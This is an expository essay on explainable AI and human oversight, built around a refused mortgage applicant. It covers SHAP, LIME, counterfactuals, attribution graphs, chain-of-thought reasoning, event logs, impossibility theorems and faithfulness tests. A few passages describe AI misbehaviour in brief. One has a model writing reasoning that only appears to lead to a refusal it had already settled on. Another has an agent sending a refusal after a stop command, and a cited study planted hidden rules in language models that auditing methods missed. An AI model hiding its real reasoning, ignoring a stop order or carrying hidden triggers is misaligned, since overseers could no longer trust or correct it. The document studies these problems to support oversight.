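| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 | 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −0.15 | −0.35 |

The two shares add up to −0.50, as they should. For any number of inputs, the share of input $i$ is

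$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is a set of inputs that we have already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the average output when we know only those. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

In this example, income and debt together lower the probability by more than the sum of their separate effects. Separately, they lower it by 0.10 and 0.30, which would leave 0.20, but the model gives 0.10. Shapley's method splits the extra 0.10 equally between them. The applicant can't tell from the final shares that the two factors interact.

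Most models can't run with an input left blank, so to treat an input as unknown, the software typically fills it in with values from other applicants and averages the results. This can produce unrealistic applicants, such as one with a student's income and a property developer's debts, and the shares then depend partly on how the model scores them. The shares also depend on the comparison group. If the bank compares this applicant only with people it approved, whose average score might be 0.85, the shares must add up to −0.75.

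The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so 20 inputs give more than a million. In practice, the software samples some of the sets or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

SHAP takes a model, one case and a set of comparison cases, and returns a positive or negative number for each input. It suits a credit officer who wants to know what to check first. Validators can average the absolute values of these numbers over thousands of cases to see which factors matter most for applicants in general. An applicant might get the numbers as percentages, such as 70% for debt and 30% for income, but would still not know how much debt to pay off.

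### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only to feed inputs to the model and read the outputs, so a bank can use it on a supplier's secret model. It works as follows:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the application, for example with an income of £31,000 or debts of £22,500.
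2. Run the complex model on each copy.
3. Give the copies that are closest to the real application the most weight.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the results.

In symbols, the software looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the complex model, $z$ runs over the altered copies, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to the real case $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complexity.

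Suppose the applicant in the Shapley example earns £30,000 and owes £24,000. LIME might estimate that, for very similar people, each £1,000 less debt raises the probability by three percentage points, while each £1,000 more income raises it by only 0.2. Income then looks almost irrelevant, although its Shapley value was −0.15. Both results can be right because the Shapley value compares this applicant with applicants in general, whereas LIME measures the effect of small changes. The applicant's income may be so low that an extra £1,000 hardly changes the probability.

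LIME's explanation can change with the size of the neighbourhood, which someone has to choose. It can also change between runs if the software picks the altered copies at random. LIME is probably most useful to developers and validators, who can try several settings, and less useful to an applicant who gets a single explanation in a letter.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also mention a later variant called anchors, which are rules that are nearly sufficient for the output, such as "if debts exceed £20,000 and income is below £35,000, the model almost always refuses". A credit officer can understand such a rule faster than a list of weights. In the ISO/IEC explainability draft's terms, an anchor is closer to a justification than to a rationale, because the model may have reached its result in another way.

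### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome. If a bank rejects a loan application $x$, the software looks for the altered application $x'$ with the smallest distance $d(x, x')$ from the original, among those for which the model's output $f(x')$ reaches the bank's threshold.

Suppose the bank lends if the probability is at least 0.50. The software keeps the applicant's income at £30,000, tries lower debts, and finds that the model's output first reaches 0.50 when the debts fall to £15,000. The bank can then write: "If you had owed £15,000 instead of £24,000, we would have offered you the loan."

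The bank can't work this out from the other two explanations. Subtracting debt's Shapley share would give 0.45, but that isn't the model's output for any particular level of debt. LIME's three percentage points per £1,000 would give 0.37 at £15,000, but a straight line that fits well close to the applicant can be quite wrong £9,000 away. To find out, the bank has to run the model on the altered application.

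The "smallest" change also has to be defined. If either raising income by £22,000 to £52,000 or cutting debt by £9,000 would have led to an offer, someone must decide which change is smaller. A common approach is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies between people. Developers also need to exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals may suit laypeople better than technical explanations. A regulator learns little from a single counterfactual, but can use the same technique as a simple test for discrimination by changing only the postcode on every application and counting how many decisions change. The test would miss discrimination through other inputs that are correlated with postcode.

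### Explaining a model as a whole

Methods for global explanations use the model and a large set of cases. *Permutation feature importance* is one of the simplest. The software shuffles one column of the data, for example so that each applicant gets someone else's income, and measures how much less accurate the model becomes. A large drop in accuracy means that the model relies heavily on income, but it does not show whether a higher income helps the applicant.

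Plots can show the direction of an input's effect. An *individual conditional expectation* plot has one curve per applicant, showing how the model's output changes as that applicant's income varies from, say, £10,000 to £100,000 while everything else stays fixed. If a higher income raises the output for half the applicants and lowers it for the other half, the average curve could be flat, and a validator who saw only the average would conclude that income doesn't matter. If the model is additive on the plotted scale, the curves are parallel, so the plot is also a quick check for interactions between income and other inputs.

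This method also creates unrealistic applicants, since few people who earn £100,000 have the debts of someone who earns £10,000. *Accumulated local effects* plots reduce the problem. The software changes each applicant's income only slightly, measures the effect among applicants with similar incomes, and adds up these effects along the income scale.

### Attribution graphs for language models

All of these methods work best when the inputs have names such as "income". A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. If it summarises a loan file, a list of shares for several thousand tokens won't help the credit officer much. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, gives the example of a model that summarises a legal document accurately, but readers can't tell which passages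 it treated as relevant or what legal knowledge it applied.

An attribution graph is a diagram of some of the model's internal steps between a prompt and one token of the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method at the AI company Anthropic. Language models of the usual kind alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues thought the MLPs' neurons too hard to read, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. They therefore built the graphs in stages:

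1. **Replace the neurons.** They trained a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from a large set of "features". Only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
2. **Correct the replacement for one prompt.** On a small test model, the best transcoder led to the same next token in only half of the test cases. So they added error terms to make up the difference, and fixed the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that prompt.
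3. **Calculate the links.** The link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection.
4. **Prune.** They dropped the least influential nodes, which typically made the graph ten times smaller and lost about 20% of the behaviour it explained.

The third stage works because the links into a feature add up to its total input, so on a single prompt each feature behaves much like a small additive model of the features before it. The graphs are still hard to interpret because even a pruned one often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Researchers therefore group similar features by hand and label the groups.

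*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. A shortcut also ran alongside this two-step route.

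The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step was real, though it doesn't show that the graph included everything else that mattered.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. One known gap was that the graphs showed which information attention moved between tokens, but not why. When the test model abbreviated "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" seemed to have almost no influence, probably because it acted through the attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen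 et al., 2025) later added explanations of those patterns to the graphs.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for making graphs of models whose parameters anyone can download. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that reads images as well as text, but still relies on human experts to work out the final diagram. *ADAG* (2026) goes back to tracing neurons, and automates both the grouping and the descriptions. This saves a lot of labour, but somebody then has to check the descriptions.

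The size of attribution graphs remains a problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. For now, attribution graphs serve developers and specialist auditors. A bank that rents a language model over the internet can't make one because it has no access to the model's internals.

### Reasoning that a model writes out

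Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. Given the Dallas question, a model might write that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Because the chain of thought is ordinary text, operators can read it without special tools.

A language model produces each token from the tokens before it, so the written steps become part of the input for the answer and can influence it. This makes them different from a post hoc explanation. If a user asks the model afterwards why it said "Austin", the new text it writes can't have affected that answer.

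The written steps may also be incomplete. Claude 3.5 Haiku got from Dallas to Austin without writing anything about Texas. Lindsey and colleagues also studied how it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before it, and suppressing them changed the ending. They found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined. Someone who read only the poem couldn't tell that the model had planned the last word before writing the line. Similarly, a model could settle on a refusal early and then write a page of reasoning that appears to lead up to it.

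Written reasoning is especially useful for agents, which repeatedly read the situation, write some reasoning, use a tool such as a database search, and read the result. Suppose a bank's agent handles mortgage applications and mistakes a monthly salary for an annual one. A Shapley value would show that income counted against the applicant, but the written reasoning might include the words "annual income: £2,500", and a credit officer would spot the mistake immediately.

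The bank can also hold each refusal letter until a person or a second program has read the reasoning, which leaves time to act on it. An agent that handles hundreds of applications a day will write more than anyone wants to read, so the second program would probably do most of the reading. Some AI companies show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which could easily leave out a detail like the £2,500.

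### Event logs

When something goes wrong, a regulator usually needs to establish what the system did before asking why. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the article applies from the same dates as Articles 13 and 14.

Article 12 gives the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and helping deployers monitor the system, but it lists their contents only for remote biometric identification. As the German engineering association VDE explains in *EU AI Act* (2025), logs for these systems must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

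Two draft standards give more detail. CEN, the European standards body, released *prEN 18229-1* for comment in May 2026. The draft is specific to the AI Act and builds on the international draft ISO/IEC 24970, circulated in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Neither was final in early June 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*), so the details may change.

CEN defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and includes an expected change that does not happen. This addition is sensible because a log of completed actions would not show such an omission. If a credit officer was supposed to review a refusal and didn't, the missing review may be the most important fact in the case.

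In the ISO/IEC draft, an entry in the log can contain a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person it came from, a code for the type of event, the data itself, and a severity level. Suppose a credit officer orders a mortgage agent to stop at 02:13:58, and the agent sends another refusal at 02:14:03. An investigator would need roughly the following, most of which appears in the ISO/IEC draft or in VDE's summary of it:

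| Question | What the log needs |
|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Component identifier, model version and settings at the time |
| What information did it have? | The application, the credit agency's reply, and conditions such as network status |
| What did it do? | The model's output, the decision, and each message or command it sent |
| Who intervened? | Stop commands, overrides and transfers of control, with the person's identity where privacy rules allow |
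| What failed? | Error codes, retries, fallback steps, and any alert to a person |
| In what order? | Accurate timestamps, and links between entries about the same application |

The last row matters because a clock error of a few seconds can change the explanation. If the officer's computer runs ten seconds fast, the stop command came at 02:13:48, and the agent had fifteen seconds to obey it. If the computer runs ten seconds slow, the refusal went out before the command. ISO/IEC would require timestamps to be as accurate as the type of event demands. Providers would have to justify the accuracy they chose and document what the system does if the log runs out of memory. Links between entries are mandatory only if they are technically feasible, relevant to the system's purpose and necessary to manage risk.

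According to CEN, logs kept under Article 12 must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is a fairly modest goal, since a mortgage agent could meet it and still have refused someone for a bad reason.

How long logs should be kept depends on the harm. If the harm is irreversible, CEN's draft requires providers to plan to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A family that loses a house to another buyer after a wrongful refusal may not discover the error for years, so the AI Act's minimum of six months could be far too short. But logs cost money, can slow the system down and often contain personal data. ISO/IEC also concedes that developers can't fully know which events are worth recording until the system is running.

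A good log also lets investigators produce explanations later. If the bank kept the inputs and the exact model version, an expert can rerun the application and calculate Shapley values or a counterfactual months after the refusal. This is harder with language models, which usually choose at random among likely next tokens, so a rerun might not produce the refusal that the applicant received. The bank would therefore need to keep the full prompt, every tool result and the model's original output, including any written reasoning.

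## What can be proved about explanation and control

### What attributions leave open

The refused mortgage applicant might learn that income had a Shapley value of −0.15 and conclude that a higher income would have helped. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP, provided the model comes from a moderately rich class such as neural networks.

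*Complete* means that the shares add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output. *Linear* means, roughly, that the method calculates each input's share from that input's curve alone when the model only adds up a separate curve for each input. These two properties determine the shares in such a model. For example, income's share is the height of the income curve at the applicant's income, minus the curve's average height.

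The slope of the curve doesn't appear in that formula, and the proof exploits this. Take two additive models that differ only in their income curves, and suppose that equal numbers of applicants earn each of three incomes:

| Income | Contribution in model A | Contribution in model B |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| £35,000 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| £60,000 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

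For an applicant on £30,000, income's share is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 in both models. But an extra £5,000 raises model A's output by 0.10 and lowers model B's by 0.05. Anyone who sees only the shares must give the same answer for both models about whether more income helps, so they will be wrong about one of them. If the class of models contains pairs like this, no test based on the shares alone can reliably answer that question.

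The theorem shows that attributions can fail this badly, but not how often they do. Model B is strange, and a bank could rule it out by requiring that the income curve never falls. If the curve is a straight line, anyone who knows the average income can tell from the share whether the line rises or falls. The theorem also doesn't apply to gradients when the question is about tiny changes, since gradients measure the effect of those changes. The simplest remedy is to run the model again with an income of £35,000. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of repeated query once someone has said exactly what they want to know.

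*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains an impossibility result for functions much simpler than strange curves, with only one group of correlated inputs. It also has a positive result for methods that give a share to a group of inputs. A bank might therefore do better to report one share for income and debt together, although the applicant would learn less about each.

Even a correct attribution can mislead people about the world. Suppose a model that predicts loan default subtracts reimbursed work expenses from card spending to estimate private spending. Work expenses may have no statistical link to default, but the model needs them to isolate private spending. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals among the methods that assign importance to such inputs. A credit officer can rightly conclude that the model uses work expenses, but not that people with high work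 expenses are riskier borrowers.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that a counterfactual gives people no information about other cases unless they can also assume some stability in the model's behaviour. If the bank writes that debts of £15,000 would have led to an offer, the applicant will assume that £14,000 would too. But a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points, so a model could approve £15,000 and still refuse £14,000. The bank could fix this by checking the lower debts and saying so in the letter.

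### Choosing a convenient explanation

These results assume that the bank wants to explain its decision honestly. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that would rather not have its decision challenged. They argue that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for an output, so the bank can choose among many plausible explanations. It can pick the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data, and even the model, since equally accurate models can have different explanations.

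Suppose a bank's model penalises certain postcodes. If the bank calculates Shapley values by comparing the applicant only with people from the same postcode, a correct calculation will give postcode a value of exactly zero, because swapping in another person's postcode changes nothing.

On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals to choose from for each person. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical person from one model and tried them on another model that had reached the same decision, fewer than half changed the second model's decision.

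This is a strong argument against letting banks choose freely, but it doesn't show that every explanation is worthless. Each of those 100 counterfactuals is a true statement about the model, and anyone with access to the model can check it. A regulator could also prescribe the method and the comparison group in advance. Bordt and colleagues would reply that no choice is uniquely correct, but a rule can remove discretion anyway, as accounting standards do. A weaker option is disclosure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes that anyone who reports an attribution also report the assumptions behind it, which would let a careful reader spot the postcode trick.

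Bordt and colleagues think an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly. That seems right for detecting discrimination, but direct testing doesn't help the applicant, who can't query the model and has only the letter. Their criticism of explanations also applies only when the two sides have opposing interests. A developer looking for bugs can benefit from seeing several explanations. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* criticises "explainability perfectionism", the view that nobody should rely on these methods until researchers have perfectly defined what they measure.

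### Many equally good models

The bank may get an arbitrary explanation even without bad intentions. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly related, no ranking of their importance can at once match the model, stay the same when the bank retrains the model, and put every input above or below every other. They checked the core proof with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

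The proof is four lines long. If two equally good models rank income and debt in opposite orders, a single ranking used for both must be wrong about one of them. The proof depends on the assumption that such pairs of models exist, and Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

The proposed solution is to train at least 25 models, average their attributions and report ties where the inputs are interchangeable. This gives a stable answer about the data, but the bank used only one model to refuse the applicant. The EU court's ruling on credit scores requires the bank to describe the procedure "actually applied", and an average that includes models it never used doesn't do that. The bank could avoid the problem by basing its decisions on the average of all the models.

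The existence of many good models also has an encouraging consequence, which is that one of them may be simple enough to read. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the *Rashomon set* as all the models $f$ in a class for which

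$$\hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the best model in the class, and $\theta$ is the extra error that we are willing to accept.

The basic argument is like drawing tickets from a drum. Suppose a class has 100,000 models, 1% of them are nearly as good as the best, and the simple models are scattered through the class at random. With 526 simple models, there is at least a 99% chance that one or more of them is good. If only 0.1% of the models are good, it takes 5,156 simple ones. ("Good" here refers to performance on the whole population, not just on the bank's past loans.)

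Simple models aren't scattered at random, so Semenova and colleagues also proved a more realistic version. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model causes only a small change in its error. Under these assumptions, if the set of good models is wide enough to hold several separate balls, each ball contains a good simple model.

The argument fails if the simple models are all clustered far from the good ones, if a slight change to a model can make its error jump, or if the set of good models is too small. Banks usually can't check these conditions directly, but if several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, that suggests the set of good models is large.

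Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that noise in outcomes also tends to leave many models about equally good. For example, two borrowers with identical files can have different outcomes because one of them loses their job, which no model can predict from the files. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) develops the mathematics and measures the share of good models on 19 datasets. Image recognition can have little of this noise, since a photo of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker for such problems and that complex neural networks dominate vision and language. The argument therefore gives a bank more reason to look for a good scorecard than it gives a hospital to look for a readable replacement for the model that interprets its scans.

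It also proves only that a simple model exists. Finding one can be very hard computationally, although Rudin reports that software can now find accurate small decision trees in seconds or minutes. In the proofs, "simple" means that the model belongs to a smaller or less complex class, which doesn't guarantee that an applicant could follow it.

### Observing and controlling a trolley

Control theory has precise tests for whether someone can work out a system's state and whether they can change it. Take a trolley on a straight track, whose state $x_t$ consists of its position and speed at step $t$. It moves according to

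$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $u_t$ is the operator's input and $y_t$ is what the operator can measure. The matrix $A$ just adds the speed to the position at each step and leaves the speed alone. The system is *controllable* if the operator can bring it from any state to any other, and *observable* if the operator can work out its starting state from the measurements and the known inputs.

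Suppose the input changes the speed and the only instrument is a speedometer. Then $B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$ and $C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$, and the tests are

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} B & AB \end{pmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 2, \qquad \operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1$$

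The state has two parts, so a rank of 2 passes and a rank of 1 fails. This trolley is controllable but not observable. The operator can move it from rest at 0 to rest at 10 by adding 10 to the speed and then subtracting 10. But the speedometer would show the same readings if the trolley had started at 50, so an operator who doesn't know where it started can't know where it is.

Now suppose the input shifts the trolley's position without affecting its speed, and the instrument measures position. Then $B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$ and $C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$, and the results are reversed:

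$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} B & AB \end{pmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = 1, \qquad \operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \end{pmatrix} = \operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 2$$

If the position goes from 3 to 5 with no input, the speed must be 2, so the operator knows the whole state. But they can't change the speed. They can keep the trolley in place by shifting it back by 2 at every step, but it rolls away as soon as they stop. Bank staff who can correct individual letters but can't change the model have a similar problem.

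The tests work because two inputs can add up to any state only if the columns $B$ and $AB$ are not multiples of each other, and two measurements determine two unknowns only if the same is true of the rows $C$ and $CA$. They apply only to linear systems with known matrices, so they can't be used on a bank. They also don't account for time limits or the strength of the controls. If each input could change the speed by at most 1, moving from 0 to 10 would take seven steps instead of two, which might be too late.

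An operator can also observe a system's state without knowing the reasons for it. The operator of the second trolley knows its position and speed exactly, but not why anyone sent it down the track. ISO/IEC's definition of "controllability" goes beyond the one in control theory by also requiring the system to show its state to the controller, so the first trolley could fail it despite passing the rank test for controllability.

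### Conditions for effective oversight

Neither rank test would notice if the operator were asleep. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add the person. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- causal power, meaning that they can really change the system or its effects (a broken stop button doesn't count)
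- epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to see what to do and when
- self-control, meaning that they can decide on an action and carry it out, which is hard if they are exhausted or if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander
- fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk

Sterz and colleagues argue that people can reliably prevent harm only if they are able to act, know that they should, have self-control and want to prevent it. A credit officer who lacks any one of these may let a wrongful refusal through. The first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. A racist admissions officer who overrides the system to reject Black applicants is therefore responsible but not an effective overseer. An overseer with no working override is neither, and it would be unfair to blame them for the system's mistakes. Participants in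 a drone experiment seem to have felt something similar. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash (*Don't blame me*, 2026).

This is an analysis of a concept, not a proof like the theorems. It relies heavily on the word "sufficient". If an officer misses an error, we can always say afterwards that their knowledge wasn't sufficient, which makes the account hard to refute but less useful to a bank that wants to know how much explanation to provide. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate, because different settings need different levels of knowledge and power, and they don't set thresholds.

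The conditions also apply to one person at a time. Suppose an analyst can recognise a faulty model but needs a manager to stop it, and the manager wouldn't recognise the fault. Neither is effective alone, but together they could be if the analyst can reach the manager quickly. Sterz and colleagues left group responsibility out for simplicity and say that their definition could be adapted to include it.

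According to their overview of what helps and hinders overseers, making a system more understandable contributes only to epistemic access, and adding ways to intervene only to causal power. Self-control and intentions depend more on the person and the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four small workshops in which people had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. An explanation for each grade would have given them more to read in the same time.

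## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

An overseer can read an explanation carefully and still not know whether it describes the model correctly, because usually nobody has a correct explanation to compare it with. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) points out that if we knew what was important to a model, we wouldn't need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, mostly by changing the input or the model and checking whether the result fits the explanation. These tests need no human subjects.

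### Deleting the important inputs

If debt is the main reason for a refusal, hiding the applicant's debt should make the model much less likely to refuse. Let $s(x)$ be the model's probability of refusing application $x$, and let $R$ be the inputs that the explanation names. Two common scores are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

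High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the inputs the explanation identified. Despite its name, sufficiency is better when low, because a low score means those inputs alone nearly reproduce the output.

Suppose a model reads annual income, monthly salary payments and debt, and refuses an applicant with probability 0.90. The two income figures carry the same information, so the model can do without either one. One explanation names income as the reason and another names debt:

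| Reason given | Refusal probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Refusal probability with only it | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Debt | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Debt is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, but income is better by sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can disagree in this way. Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts the size of changes in the output.

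Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of the explanation should determine which score to use. Their example is the letter that US lenders must send to refused borrowers, stating the "principal reasons". They examined one US bank's proposed procedure for picking the reasons and found that the letter's purpose justified some of the procedure's choices and left others open. In the example above, comprehensiveness seems the wrong score for a letter. It gives income a score of zero only because the bank holds the figure twice, but a pay rise would change both copies.

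Some scores are also too easy for certain methods, such as SHAP. One score checks whether the shares credited to the input features add up to the change in the model's output, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that methods designed to make them add up pass trivially.

Deletion also requires choosing a replacement value. Replacing £24,000 of debt with zero makes the borrower look unusually safe. The refusal probability will probably fall by less if the software uses the average debt, which makes the borrower look ordinary. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects how explanation methods rank.

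### Retraining without them

A more basic problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues tested this with an image classifier that labelled 76.68% of ordinary photos correctly. When they replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, with a uniform colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new model trained on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still there, and the first model had failed mainly because its training data contained no such photos. A deletion test can therefore give an explanation a high score for picking pixels whose removal disrupts the model, even if those pixels didn't matter to the original output.

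Their remedy was remove and retrain, or ROAR. They removed the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained a new model from scratch, and measured its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy meant that the method had ranked the pixels better. They tested 18 variants of explanation methods on three image datasets and trained five models for each condition. The basic methods did no better than picking pixels at random, but VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, did far better.

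ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it tests a retrained model rather than the original. If the bank deletes annual income and retrains, the new model can learn to use the monthly salary payments, even if the original didn't use them.

ROAR also favours explanations that mark solid regions over those that mark scattered pixels. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each bird photo without using any model to choose which half. A retrained model still got 71% right when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed one solid rectangle. They then blurred heat maps from explanation methods. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

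Another solution is to train the original model on inputs with missing values. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of training in its definition of faithfulness, which requires an attribution to predict the effects of a set of changes that the developers trained the model to handle. A bank could do this by hiding random fields during training, but not if it gets a finished model from a supplier.

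### Randomising the model

A quicker test checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the model has learned, so a heat map meant to show which pixels are important to the model should change too.

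Guided backpropagation's heat maps hardly changed when the network was randomized. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed the test. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, were scrambled, which someone judging the picture by eye could easily have missed.

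Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation matches the model, because a method that turned the model's weights into meaningless noise would also pass. Failing it isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. It still seems right that a bank shouldn't use an explanation method that would give the same reasons for a model with random weights.

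### Planting a known answer

Researchers can also build an artificial case in which they know the correct explanation. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) created data whose parts they could change without leaving odd gaps, such as silhouettes of birds with or without wings. They trained a model on each kind of data, measured how its output responded when they changed one part, and used that response as the correct explanation. They measured the model's behaviour because a model may not learn the rule its developers intended.

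They tested nine methods. The table gives the average similarity to the correct explanation for four of them, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Images | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE (hides random regions) | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |

No method did well on every kind of data it was tried on. The gradient's 0.98 came from a table with only three inputs and a smooth formula. That result is encouraging for banks, whose data mostly come in tables, but a loan file has many more inputs, and they are often correlated.

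I would be careful with the low scores as well.

KernelSHAP used 25 samples per image and LIME used 1,500, so other settings might change the ranking. SHAP also averages over many combinations of inputs, whereas the correct explanation here comes from changing one part at a time, so some of the mismatch may arise because the two measure different things.

*Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) planted rules in language models so that certain input features triggered a known behaviour. On a scale where 1 means always ranking a relevant feature first, SHAP scored 0.42 on the GPT models and 0.33 on the Llama models. Decision trees recovered none of the rules exactly. An auditor who relied on either method would have missed many of the planted behaviours.

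### Stability and misleading explanations

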